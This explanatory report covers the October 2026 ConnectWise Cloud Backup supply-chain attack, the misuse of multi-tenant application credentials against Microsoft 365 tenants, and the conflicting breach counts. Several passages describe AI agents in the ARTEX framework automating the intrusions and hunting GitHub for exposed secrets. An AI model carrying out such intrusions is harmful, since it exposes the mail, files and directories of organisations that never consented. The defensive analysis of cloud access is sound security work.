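# The 2026 ConnectWise Cloud Backup attack and Storm-0940's use of ARTEX

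## What happened and how it became public

In the ConnectWise Cloud Backup attack, a supply-chain attack in October 2026, intruders obtained credentials for ConnectWise's backup application and used them to try to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 environments. On October 21 Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, its name for a group that has been active since 2021 and that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. According to Microsoft, the group automated its attacks with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and run penetration tests. Organisations commission these trial break-ins to find their weak points. An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it choose actions, use tools and act on the results. Microsoft said the group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through ConnectWise's applications, but did not say how many it entered.

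### The companies and their customers

ConnectWise is an American software company that sells most of its products to managed service providers (MSPs), outside firms that run the IT of other, usually smaller, organisations. By the company's count, more than 100,000 MSPs use its platform, and each may have dozens or hundreds of clients, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access*. A client can therefore depend on ConnectWise's software without ever having dealt with the company. This slowed warnings in October, because ConnectWise repeatedly had to ask resellers and distributors to pass its instructions on to whoever administered each client's systems.

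ConnectWise acquired Cloud Backup when it bought SkyKick in 2024, and many MSPs still use the old name. The product copies a client's email, files and Teams chats so that the client can restore them after an accidental deletion or a ransomware attack. It works on the client's tenant, the organisation's separate environment in Microsoft's cloud, which holds its accounts, mail and files. An administrator in each tenant approves the application once, and it can then sign in without a person present. Security writers call customers in this position downstream organisations, which here means those whose tenants had a ConnectWise application installed.

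Huntress, a security company that monitors small and mid-sized businesses for intrusions, published the first detailed account of the attack. It was also one of the targets. According to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026), the intruder added a credential to Huntress's application in one tenant, and Huntress later found and removed that credential.

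Microsoft operates the cloud in which the sign-ins took place, and its researchers investigated the attack and named the attacker. It had a wider view of the attack than any other party, but it also had a commercial stake in who was blamed. Microsoft wrote that the activity did not stem from a compromise of its systems or a vulnerability in them, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. Huntress's first findings are at least consistent with that. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), the sign-ins used a type of credential that ConnectWise kept in its own tenant, so nothing a customer did could have produced it.

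### Chronology

ConnectWise posted timestamped notices in a public log, *Latest Advisories* (2026). Microsoft published its findings on its security blog in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Kapko's article for the news site CyberScoop, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), quoted that post at length. A month later, Microsoft published a second post, *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). Times in the table are in UTC.

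| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Storm-0940 is by now using ARTEX in a campaign against hundreds of organisations worldwide. | Microsoft, in Kapko |
| October 10–14 | The group's infrastructure tries likely passwords against accounts at eight organisations, without success. | Microsoft, in Kapko |
| October 15, 03:44 | In one tenant an intruder uses a ConnectWise application to give that application the role of Global Administrator, the widest control over a tenant. | Huntress, in IntelFusions and Help Net Security |
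| October 15, 06:13–08:34 | Someone signs in to tenant after tenant as the Cloud Backup application, from a commercial hosting provider. | Huntress, in IntelFusions |
| October 15 | The first public reports of a compromise at ConnectWise appear. | Microsoft, in The Vanguard USA |
| October 16, 17:47 | ConnectWise publishes its first notice. | ConnectWise |
| October 16 | Huntress issues a public alert. By 19:00 it has confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants. | iTnews, IntelFusions |
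| October 17, 05:01 | ConnectWise announces that it has found unauthorised access to its application identities and is shutting off Cloud Backup's access. | ConnectWise |
| October 17, 07:00 | ConnectWise disables seven application identities. | ConnectWise |
| October 21, 18:23 | Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940. | Microsoft |
| October 21, 22:00 | ConnectWise endorses the attribution, citing intelligence that Microsoft had shared with it. | ConnectWise |
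| By October 26 | News reports describe the figure of 2,250 tenants in Microsoft's post as attempted access. | Several outlets, discussed below |
| November 19 | ConnectWise reports that it has fully restored Cloud Backup. | ConnectWise |
| November 25 | Microsoft names Storm-0940 among six groups that have abused ARTEX. | Microsoft |

The misuse that outsiders have documented took place on October 15, but it may have begun earlier. ConnectWise told customers to search their sign-in records from October 13 onwards, and back to October 1 if they still had them. Huntress advised administrators to look for any application credential added since October 13. Both companies had reason to start from that date, because on October 13 and 14 someone had used the same hosting address to guess passwords at four law firms that Huntress monitors. The attempts locked two accounts, but the person didn't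 get into any.

The intrusion at 03:44 on October 15 also suggests that the attack was more than one automated sweep. It came about two and a half hours before the run of sign-ins that Huntress timed, and went through a different ConnectWise product, the Cloud Management application for Microsoft Teams. Within about five minutes, the intruder had added credentials to two other trusted applications in the customer's tenant. So at least one customer had lost control of its tenant before the broad sweep began.

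ConnectWise's public description of the problem became more serious in stages. On October 16 the company reported "recent attempts of unauthorized access" and said that containment measures were in place. A little over an hour later, Huntress had a confirmed count of tenants in which the attempts had succeeded. Early on October 17, a little over eleven hours after its first notice, ConnectWise reported actual unauthorised access to "application identities", the accounts that programs, rather than people, use to sign in to a tenant. The company's standing summary did not change to unauthorised access to application *credentials*, the secrets that prove such an identity, until its notice of 12:45 on October 21. Huntress had described a stolen credential from the start, and ConnectWise itself had cancelled the shared credentials on October 17, so the new wording reflected what both companies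 already knew.

Neither ConnectWise nor Huntress named a culprit in that first week. Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* reported that ConnectWise declined to discuss attribution. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* already cited Microsoft's researchers on the permissions that the attackers had exploited. The attackers were not named as Storm-0940 until the post of October 21.

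Kapko's report of October 21 included Microsoft's statement that several threat actors in different regions were using ARTEX. The post of November 25 named them as Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In the meantime, Huntress had published a second analysis, *AI, Scripts, Operator*, which described its own records as consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI-driven attack.

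### When ConnectWise found out

Published accounts date ConnectWise's discovery of the attack to October 14, 15, 16 or 17, mostly because they treat different events as the discovery.

ConnectWise began investigating suspicious activity on October 15, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security, also drawing on the company, gives that day as the date ConnectWise discovered the breach, while ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* gives October 16. ConnectWise issued its first public notice on October 16 and announced on October 17 that it had identified unauthorised access to its application identities.

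The October 14 date comes from ConnectWise, which writes in the questions and answers beneath its log that it began its response "upon discovery on October 14, 2026". It does not say what it discovered. Read literally, this means ConnectWise knew of a problem before the sign-ins that Huntress recorded on October 15. Time zones might explain the earlier date instead, since 03:44 UTC on October 15 was still the evening of October 14 across the mainland United States. But ConnectWise dates its notices in UTC and has not offered that explanation.

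The discovery date matters because the stolen credentials kept working until ConnectWise shut off the application's access on October 17. Even if discovery came at the very end of October 15, the shutdown was more than a day later. If discovery came on October 14 in UTC, the gap was more than two days and covered the whole sweep. ConnectWise has not described the containment measures it reported on October 16, so outsiders cannot judge how much they limited the attacker in the last hours before the shutdown.

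### What each party could observe

Every one of these sign-ins passed through Microsoft's identity system, so Microsoft could count attempts across thousands of tenants, including those that no outside security firm watched, and connect them with the failed password guessing of the preceding days. It also had evidence of what followed in some tenants: reconnaissance, new credentials on applications, and changes to identities, groups and privileged roles. It had less evidence of data theft, and cautioned that a successful sign-in "does not necessarily indicate that customer data was accessed or exfiltrated". Huntress added that Microsoft does not log some kinds of reading by applications, so an empty log cannot prove that nobody read the mail.

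Huntress presented its count of affected tenants as a minimum, because it monitors only its own customers and the credential worked in any tenant that had approved the application. In the affected tenants it monitored, it could reconstruct events almost minute by minute. By about October 19 it had examined one account in detail and found no sign of access to email or files. Todyl, another security firm with affected customers, described what the application's permissions would have allowed an intruder to read and write, but ITPro's report of that description gives no evidence that the intruder used the permissions that way.

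ConnectWise could inspect its own infrastructure and the backup archives stored there, but not its customers' tenants, and it said this was by design. Although its software could read those customers' mail, the company has no access to the audit and activity logs within their tenants, where traces of an intruder would be. This limits two of its reassurances. ConnectWise reported no successful threat activity after 05:00 on October 17 "in the environments we monitor", which excludes the environments the attacker was trying to enter. It also reported no indication that anyone had compromised the backup archives, but that finding covers only stored copies, not live mailboxes.

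The affected organisations, or the MSPs acting for them, held the remaining evidence, but it could soon be lost. Microsoft's identity system normally keeps sign-in and audit records for seven days on its free plan and 30 days on the paid plans, as ConnectWise warned in its technical guide. A tenant on the free plan that had not exported its records would have lost those of October 15 by about October 22, a day after Microsoft named the attacker. Upgrading afterwards does not restore expired records. The relevant entries were also easy to miss, because Microsoft lists sign-ins by applications separately from the user sign-ins that administrators see by default. For many small organisations, Microsoft may now be the only party still able to tell whether an intruder got in.

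### What Microsoft disclosed and how it worded the figure

Microsoft's post listed the sectors under attack, the number of tenants the group tried to enter, the rate of sign-in attempts and the dates of the password guessing. Microsoft also wrote that in several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in its cloud in under three hours.

Microsoft was much vaguer about results. It wrote that most of the targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations" and that "multiple customer environments" showed activity beyond the sign-in. Kapko noted that Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate a success rate for the ConnectWise operation or the wider campaign.

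The other large gap is how the intruders obtained ConnectWise's credentials, which the company has not publicly explained. In October it said this was still under investigation. Its later answers, which it kept updating into November, address a possible product flaw only by stating that the investigation had identified unauthorised use of application credentials. That does not explain where the attacker got them.

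No count of breaches was available, so news coverage relied mostly on the 2,250 figure, and its exact wording mattered. News reports quote the sentence from Microsoft's post in two versions. Kapko's October 21 report in CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to reach" more than 2,250 tenants. The Vanguard USA's version has "to attempt to sign-in to" instead of "to reach" but is otherwise the same. The Vanguard USA also said that CyberScoop's version differed from the text of the post.

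"Reach" is ambiguous. An attacker can reach a tenant's sign-in service and get no further, but many readers will take the word to mean that the attacker got in. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) used the stronger meaning in its headline, which described hackers breaching more than 2,250 companies, although the article itself described attempts to enter.

Microsoft probably changed the text, but the evidence is circumstantial and no outlet reports a correction notice. Kapko's version appears in quotation marks both under the headline and in the body, so a copying error is unlikely. Microsoft's timestamps show a modification at 18:26 UTC on October 21, three minutes after publication, but not what changed. CyberScoop published about three and a half hours later. Either Microsoft altered the sentence after Kapko had copied it, or Kapko was working from an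 earlier text, such as an advance press copy.

If the post was revised, the change came quickly, because Infosecurity Magazine (2026) already described the group as attempting to sign in to the tenants in its October 22 report. On October 26, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) also described the post as an account of attempted access through stolen application credentials. It reported Microsoft's distinction between that activity and the failed password guessing. Kapko had drawn the same distinction on the first day, so nothing suggests that any revision changed more than the one phrase.

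According to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*, which relies on a report by The Epoch Times, Microsoft clarified that the figure refers to attempted access, not confirmed breaches.

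## How one supplier's credentials opened many organisations

Storm-0940 could try more than 2,250 tenants with a handful of credentials because of how outside software gets access to Microsoft's cloud. Once a customer approves a supplier's application, the application signs in with a credential that the supplier keeps and the customer never sees. Cloud Backup worked this way, as do many other products that connect to Microsoft 365.

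### How an application gets into a tenant

Suppose a small accountancy firm, Alder, pays an MSP, Brightwater, to run its computers, and Brightwater recommends a backup service from a supplier, Larkspur (all three are invented). Larkspur has already registered its application in its own Microsoft tenant and set up a credential for it there. The credential may be a secret, which works like a long password, or a certificate, which lets the application prove that it holds a particular digital key.

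Brightwater sends Alder's administrator a link. She signs in with her password and a code from her phone, reads the list of permissions the application requests, and approves them, a step known as consent. Microsoft then creates an application identity, which it calls a service principal, for Larkspur's product in Alder's tenant and records what the product may do there. ConnectWise offers a similar procedure for Cloud Backup, in which the MSP sends its customer an automatic email or link, so the MSP no longer needs the rights to approve the application in the customer's tenant.

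That night Larkspur's servers start copying Alder's mail. They present the credential to Microsoft and specify Alder's tenant. Microsoft checks that the credential belongs to Larkspur's application and that Alder has approved that application. It then issues an access token, a pass that usually lasts about an hour, without anyone at Alder having to do anything. With the token, the servers can request data through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change mail, files, users and settings in Microsoft 365.

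Brightwater has 60 clients on the same service. Larkspur's product is a multi-tenant application, meaning that many tenants have approved it and it can act in each of them. Each tenant has its own record of what the application may do, but Larkspur's servers use the same credential to enter the tenants of all 60 clients and of every other MSP's clients. iTnews reported that the ConnectWise credential worked in the same way.

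A thief who copies Larkspur's credential can do what Larkspur's servers do, from anywhere. The thief's requests go straight to Microsoft, bypassing Larkspur's and Brightwater's systems, so neither company has a record of them. ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, explained in Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026), an interview for the trade magazine CRN, that this was why ConnectWise could not see into its customers' tenants.

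A thief who has a supplier's credentials still depends on the customer having approved the supplier's application. On October 15 someone also tried the ConnectWise application on organisations that mostly did not use the company's products. Those attempts failed where the application had no identity in the organisation's tenant, according to Huntress's findings in Help Net Security.

However, an approval can remain in place after an organisation stops using the product. If Alder moves to another backup service and nobody removes or disables Larkspur's identity, the old credential still works. ITPro reported that ConnectWise told its partners to check tenants with dormant SkyKick connections too. Some of the organisations at risk may therefore have stopped using the product long before the attack.

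### Why passwords and second factors played no part

Many organisations protect their users' accounts with multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, after the password. Microsoft does not ask for this second proof when a backup program signs in, because no person is there to provide it. Justin Kohler, chief product officer of the security company SpecterOps, told Infosecurity Magazine that multi-factor authentication did not apply because the attacker had used an application sign-in, with no user or device involved.

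Excellent passwords and a second factor on every account would therefore not have kept the thief out of Alder. Changing every employee's password afterwards would not have removed the thief's access either. Storm-0940's attempts to guess passwords failed, but the stolen credentials let it in without a password.

Application access has advantages over the older method, which was to give the supplier an administrator's user name and password. That gave the supplier all of the administrator's powers, and the customer could not easily tell from its records whether the program or the person had acted. With an application identity, the customer can see a list of the application's permissions and switch it off without locking anybody out. The weakness is that the security of thousands of customers may depend on how well one supplier protects a single credential.

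When a supplier cancels a stolen credential, Microsoft stops issuing new access tokens for it. ConnectWise warned that tokens already issued might remain usable until they expired, according to Help Net Security. A thief who collected tokens just before the cancellation could have kept using them for a short time afterwards.

### What Cloud Backup was allowed to do

A backup service needs unusually wide access. ConnectWise advertises protection for mail in Exchange, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and data in Teams, Groups and the task manager Planner. It also advertises protection for Entra ID, Microsoft's identity and sign-in system, which contains an organisation's directory of users, groups and applications.

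The application needs read access to copy this material and write access to restore it, such as when it puts messages back into a deleted mailbox. Anyone who held the credential had both kinds of access.

Someone who can write to an organisation's directory may be able to change who has access to what, which is more dangerous than being able to damage or forge messages in a mailbox. Cybernews reported that Microsoft's researchers found the application had permission to read and write directory data. A backup product can have a legitimate reason to hold that permission, since it needs write access to restore directory entries. ConnectWise's *Why Entra ID protection should be part of your Microsoft 365 backup* (2025) announced that Cloud Backup could now back up and recover Entra ID. A customer that wanted only its mail and files copied would have had little use for that permission.

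Help Net Security reported that other ConnectWise applications, used for Cloud Management, gave themselves administrator roles, mostly over Exchange, in roughly 50 of the organisations that Huntress monitors. The software signature on those events matched that of ConnectWise's own applications, so Huntress suspected the company's routine automation rather than the attacker, although ConnectWise had not confirmed this. If Huntress was right, an administrator who noticed such a change in October would have had trouble telling ordinary maintenance from an intrusion.

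Kohler thought backup tools need broad access to read and restore data, and there is no obvious way to avoid this for reading. Write access is needed less often, because a service copies data every day but restores it only occasionally. A supplier could in principle use one application identity that can only read and a second that can write, and keep the second switched off until a customer needs a restore. This would make it harder for a thief to alter a tenant, but it would not protect confidentiality, because the reading credential alone would expose every mailbox.

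### Microsoft's software, the backup archives and the access customers had granted

The public evidence does not indicate that anyone hacked Microsoft 365 or stole ConnectWise's backups, although reports of the attack can give either impression.

ConnectWise agreed with Microsoft that no flaw in Microsoft's systems was involved. Microsoft could be expected to say this, but ConnectWise had every reason to point to a flaw if it had found one. "This has nothing to do with Microsoft," Raissipour said in Haranas's *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (2026), an interview published on October 19. The failed sign-ins in tenants without the application also suggest that Microsoft's checks were working, since the system refused a valid credential where nobody had approved its use.

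A flaw in ConnectWise's own software is a separate possibility. In October the company said it had not established whether a product vulnerability had contributed, according to Help Net Security. By October 28 Raissipour had told Kovar that ConnectWise had reviewed its code to make sure it had no vulnerability of that kind. He did not say what the credential thieves had exploited.

ConnectWise keeps the backups encrypted and separate from the live service, and Raissipour told Haranas that the company had no evidence of anyone accessing them. An intruder who could already reach the live mailboxes and files would have needed the backups mainly for older versions and deleted items.

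The evidence shows that the attackers misused access that customers had granted. The customers' administrators had approved a genuine product from a genuine company, and Microsoft's system still applied that approval when someone else presented the company's credential. Microsoft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, described the attackers as "taking advantage of the already established trust by these apps within a tenant".

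The early accounts made that misuse sound narrower than it was. Huntress at first mentioned a single credential, and Raissipour told Haranas that the problem was limited to one service and its credentials. He said ConnectWise had suspended Cloud Management only as a precaution and had seen no activity there. But Huntress had already found a Cloud Management application making itself Global Administrator in a customer's tenant. Two days after the interview, Microsoft wrote that the attackers had acquired the identities of "multiple ConnectWise cloud applications". Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Microsoft described one burst of sign-ins using four application credentials. Raissipour may have meant only that ConnectWise had seen nothing in its own systems. But his reassurance was too strong for customers, because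 anyone who had checked only the backup application would have missed the others.

### Whether this was a supply chain attack

In a supply chain attack, intruders reach their targets through a supplier the targets trust. Microsoft put "supply chain compromise" in the title of its October 21 post. ConnectWise wrote the same day that "one trusted connection can open the door to many organizations", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Help Net Security explained that the label fit because a single compromise at the vendor had reached the customers of many MSPs at once.

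Some definitions are stricter. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry for supply chain compromise covers tampering with a product or its delivery before the customer receives it. A separate entry, "trusted relationship", covers intruders who go through an organisation that already has access to the target, such as an IT contractor. No one has reported that Storm-0940 altered a ConnectWise update, so the October attack fits the second entry better. Under the broader definition, which Microsoft and most news reports use, it is plainly a supply chain attack.

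The distinction has practical consequences, as three earlier attacks show.

The SolarWinds attack was discovered in December 2020, and the American government later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders hid a back door in updates to Orion, a program large organisations use to manage their networks. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and the company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. Those customers could find, study and remove the contaminated file on their own machines. ConnectWise's customers had no such file, because the application ran on the supplier's side and the software had not changed.

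Kaseya, like ConnectWise, sells software to MSPs. In July 2021 the ransomware gang REvil exploited flaws in Kaseya's VSA, a program MSPs use to manage their clients' computers, and used it to send ransomware to those clients. Kaseya estimated that the attack had reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses those customers served. The attackers went through servers that the MSPs ran, so an MSP could protect its clients by switching off its server and later installing Kaseya's fix. The ConnectWise intruders bypassed the MSPs, so patching every machine an MSP owned would not have closed the route into its clients' tenants.

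The Salesloft Drift attack is the closest of the three. In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a chat tool for company websites, to export data from its customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep their sales and customer records. Google's researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. These attackers also exploited permissions that customers had granted to an outside product. They used tokens that Drift already held, whereas Storm-0940 could use its stolen credentials to request new tokens for any tenant that had approved the application.

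An even closer precedent came in May 2025, when the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned about attacks on Commvault, which also sells backup for Microsoft 365. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) reported that intruders might have obtained application secrets that Commvault stored, and with them access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. The agency believed this might be part of a larger campaign against cloud applications with default configurations and elevated permissions. ConnectWise and its customers therefore had a public warning about this kind of attack on this kind of product about 17 months before October 2026.

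### How the attackers got the credentials

Nobody has publicly explained how Storm-0940 obtained the credentials. On October 28, after the attack, Raissipour told Kovar that ConnectWise had known of "a couple of credentials" in its test environment that lacked two-factor authentication, and had extended it to all its test accounts. He mentioned this as one of several improvements and did not say that the attackers had used those accounts to get in.

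The other disclosure came a week later. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for exposed application secrets. Agents then used those secrets to act inside the affected organisations. Storm-0940 also used ARTEX, but Microsoft's summary of that research does not mention ConnectWise, and the method's success against other companies is not evidence that anyone used it against ConnectWise.

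A full explanation must account for the loss of credentials for several applications, including at least one outside Cloud Backup. It would also help customers judge whether ConnectWise's repairs address the cause. Salesloft gave its customers such an explanation much sooner. Within about two weeks of Google's public warning in August 2025, it reported that the intruders had entered its GitHub account months earlier and later taken the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

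### What each party could have controlled

Customers decided whether to allow the application into their tenants, but they had little control after that. An administrator could decline the product, remove it when it was no longer in use, or disable it at any time, but could not change ConnectWise's credential or require a second factor for it.

She also lacked one control that would have suited this attack well. Microsoft's Conditional Access lets an organisation refuse sign-ins from unexpected places. Cloud Backup normally signs in from within Microsoft's cloud, while the sweep that Huntress timed on October 15 came from a commercial hosting provider, so a rule based on location might have stopped it. But Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* pointed out that Microsoft's documentation excludes third-party multi-tenant applications from the version of Conditional Access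 that covers software. The essay adds that customers have other administrative controls, and should find out which of these apply to each supplier instead of assuming that a policy for employees covers everything.

MSPs usually choose the product and often manage their clients' tenants, so in practice they would have to monitor the application's sign-ins. ConnectWise's security chief, Patrick Beggs, had given them similar advice before the attack. In CRN's *ConnectWise CISO*, he told them to scrutinise the applications, vendors and service accounts they had already let in. The advice was sound, but it would have led many MSPs to scrutinise ConnectWise's own backup product, which they had good commercial reasons to keep.

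Not every MSP can do this work. Keith Nelson, who runs the Californian MSP Vistem Solutions, employs someone full-time to watch the logs and said that smaller firms could not afford to (Burke, *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*, 2026). He also praised ConnectWise for providing scripts that help MSPs search for signs of intrusion.

ConnectWise had the most control before the theft. It decided where to keep the credentials, which permissions to request, and how closely to watch for misuse. It was also the only party that could cancel the credentials for everyone at once. Its repairs give some idea of what it could have done earlier. Raissipour told Kovar that the company had replaced all its service keys, issued new credentials for its application identities, added monitoring, reviewed its code and tightened its test accounts. Because the cause of the theft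 is unknown, it is unclear whether any of these measures would have prevented it.

ConnectWise says in its defence that it acted decisively once it understood the problem. Raissipour told Burke that existing security measures had helped the company identify what was happening and turn it off. Shutting down the service cut off more than 2,300 partners and stopped scheduled backups. Raissipour also argued that attacks by AI now unfold within seconds, too fast for people reading logs to keep up. That is a fair point about detection, but it doesn't address how the credentials were exposed. The company conceded more about its communication. Raissipour told Kovar that it had learned a lesson about transparency, and promised to address the attack openly at ConnectWise's conference the following week.

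Microsoft controlled the access checks. It said its systems had no vulnerability, but that does not address Eurasia Review's complaint that customers lack a control even when everything works as Microsoft intended. Raissipour told Burke that ConnectWise was discussing additional protections with Microsoft, but gave no details. ConnectWise was also building its own tool to detect the misuse of service credentials because, in his view, products made for large enterprises were too complex for small MSPs and did not work well across many tenants.

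Microsoft was stricter about the application's return. The old one was still registered under the name SkyKick, and Raissipour told Kovar that Microsoft took a couple of extra days to confirm that ConnectWise was not a scammer posing as SkyKick. Customers then had to approve the new application in every tenant. Raissipour estimated that this would take five to ten minutes per tenant, or five to ten hours for an MSP with 60 clients.

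## Who was targeted and how many were breached

Intruders tried to enter 2,250 tenants and used ConnectWise's stolen credentials to sign in to at least 162. The true number of breached tenants is almost certainly higher, because the 162 were counted by Huntress, which could see only its own customers. The intruders changed roles and credentials in some tenants, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they took data from any.

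### Five stages, from target list to stolen data

News reports have used "affected" for anything from a failed sign-in to a full break-in, which explains much of the confusion about the attack's size. An accurate count has to separate five stages: inclusion on a target list, an attempted sign-in, a successful sign-in, a change inside the tenant, and data theft. Alder, the invented accountancy firm with the cloud backup service, can serve as an example.

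Alder is on a target list if the attackers have picked it for an attempt. The best proof would be the list itself, recovered from a server the attackers used. Without it, investigators must infer a list from the pattern of attempts. Tom's Hardware reported that Huntress did so after seeing sign-ins move through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Alder might never learn it was on a list if the attackers stopped before reaching it.

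Microsoft's identity system records attempted sign-ins whether or not they succeed. Alder's real backup service signs in too, so investigators also need evidence that ties an attempt to the attackers. In October this was mainly the hosting provider's internet address.

If the sign-in succeeds, Microsoft has accepted the credential and issued an access token for Alder's tenant. The intruder can then read Alder's mail, but may not have done so.

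Changes inside a tenant, such as a new administrator role or a new credential on another application, appear in the audit log, but investigators again have to distinguish the attackers' changes from legitimate ones. Huntress suspected that ConnectWise's own automation had changed roles in roughly 50 tenants, so those tenants do not belong in a count of the attackers' changes.

Data theft means the intruder copied mail, files or other content out of Alder's tenant. The evidence would be records of an application reading particular messages or files, or someone else having Alder's documents. Theft is hard to prove and even harder to rule out, because Microsoft does not log some kinds of reading by applications.

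An intruder could also have used the backup application's existing read permission to copy every mailbox in Alder's tenant without changing anything there. An audit log with no suspicious changes would therefore not mean that the mail was safe.

### The published counts

Microsoft wrote on October 21 that Storm-0940 had targeted "hundreds of organizations" since September and had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants after gaining access to ConnectWise's applications.

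The ConnectWise operation was part of the campaign, yet the figure given for it is larger than the figure for the whole campaign. Microsoft has not explained how the two relate. It probably used "hundreds" for organisations the group had singled out and counted the tenants the group tried through ConnectWise separately. Organisations with more than one tenant are unlikely to account for the gap, because so many of ConnectWise's end customers are small.

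By 19:00 UTC on October 16, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants, a count it later raised to about 173. A broader search then found almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address. "Over 300 of these succeeded," Huntress wrote. ITPro, which quotes the statement, dates the finding to October 19, while Tom's Hardware puts it a day after the first count, around October 17.

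That sentence leaves some doubt about what Huntress counted. "These" most naturally refers to tenants, and Cybernews read it that way, reporting more than 300 compromised organisations. But Infobae (2026) reported more than 300 successful access *attempts*, and several of those could have been in one tenant.

Reports also conflict on where the activity came from. In the same paragraph, Help Net Security gave two origins for the attempts in the nearly 1,000 tenants, first the attackers' address and then Microsoft's internal cloud network. It added that Huntress had not established that one operator was behind both. If the attempts came from Microsoft's network, some of the 300 successes might be ordinary backups, because the genuine service runs in Microsoft's cloud. However, ITPro's direct quotation from Huntress is better evidence, and it ties the activity to the attackers' address, as do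 reports by iTnews and Tom's Hardware.

ITPro reported that Huntress had seen the intruders follow the same procedure to make changes inside two tenants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft found such activity in "multiple customer environments" but gave no number. Microsoft also said the group achieved lasting privileged access at "many organizations". CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* explained this as high-level access that could continue even after a clean-up. Microsoft was describing the wider campaign, so "many organizations" does not indicate how many ConnectWise customers were breached.

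| Stage | Published figure | Source and date | What the source could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a target list | "Hundreds of organizations" | Microsoft, October 21, in Infosecurity Magazine | The wider campaign since September |
| Attempted sign-in | More than 2,250 tenants | Microsoft, October 21, in Tom's Hardware | Sign-ins across Microsoft's cloud |
| Attempted sign-in | Almost 1,000 tenants | Huntress, by October 19, in ITPro | Its own customers; one internet address |
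| Attempted sign-in | 16 tenants, all attempts unsuccessful | Huntress, by October 19, in iTnews | Its own customers; a separate wave on October 15 |
| Successful sign-in | 162 tenants | Huntress, October 16, in ITPro | Its own customers |
| Successful sign-in | About 173 tenants | Huntress, in a later count | Its own customers |
| Successful sign-in | Over 300 of the almost 1,000 | Huntress, by October 19, in ITPro | Its own customers; one internet address |
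| Change inside the tenant | 2 tenants | Huntress, by October 19, in ITPro | Its own customers |
| Change inside the tenant | "Multiple customer environments" | Microsoft, October 21, in Infosecurity Magazine | ConnectWise's customers in Microsoft's cloud |
| Data taken | No published count | | |

### Why the counts cannot be combined

Adding the figures would count the same tenants several times. The 162 tenants had sign-ins from the address that Huntress used for its broader search, so they are almost certainly among the 300, and the 300 are part of the almost 1,000. Microsoft could see sign-ins across its whole cloud, so its figure of 2,250 probably includes most of Huntress's tenants.

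Huntress's 162 confirmed tenants are about 7% of Microsoft's 2,250, but that figure is at best a lower bound on the attack's success rate. Microsoft's total includes attempts on organisations that Huntress did not monitor, where Huntress could not see successful sign-ins.

Huntress's two later figures at least come from the same search, and they give a breach rate of about 30%. Applying that rate to Microsoft's total would give roughly 700 breached tenants, but this estimate is unreliable. Huntress's customers are mostly small and mid-sized businesses, many of them run by MSPs, and they may have used Cloud Backup more or less often than the other organisations the attackers tried. Huntress also searched for only one address, while ConnectWise, according to ITPro, told customers to look for two more.

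It is also unclear why about two thirds of the attempts in Huntress's search failed. Most of those tenants may not have had the application, in which case the rate mainly measures how accurate the attackers' list was. But something may have blocked attempts on tenants that did have it, and other customers would want to know what that was.

The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". Microsoft did not say whether it was counting organisations or attempts. A count of attempts would consist largely of the failed password guesses, of which there were more than 151,000 at only eight organisations. If Microsoft was counting organisations, the group could have entered 1,100 of the 2,250 tenants and still have failed at most of them.

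CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that a different group with links to China, which it calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from October 17. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. Microsoft did not publish both the number of attacks and the number of confirmed intrusions for ConnectWise's customers. CrowdStrike's figures can't be used to estimate Storm-0940's success, because the two groups used different ways in.

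### How attempts became breaches in the headlines

Within hours of Microsoft's post, a headline claimed that a Chinese AI agent had "hacked 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants". Early on October 22, WindowsForum (2026) pointed out in *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* that Microsoft had reported something narrower.

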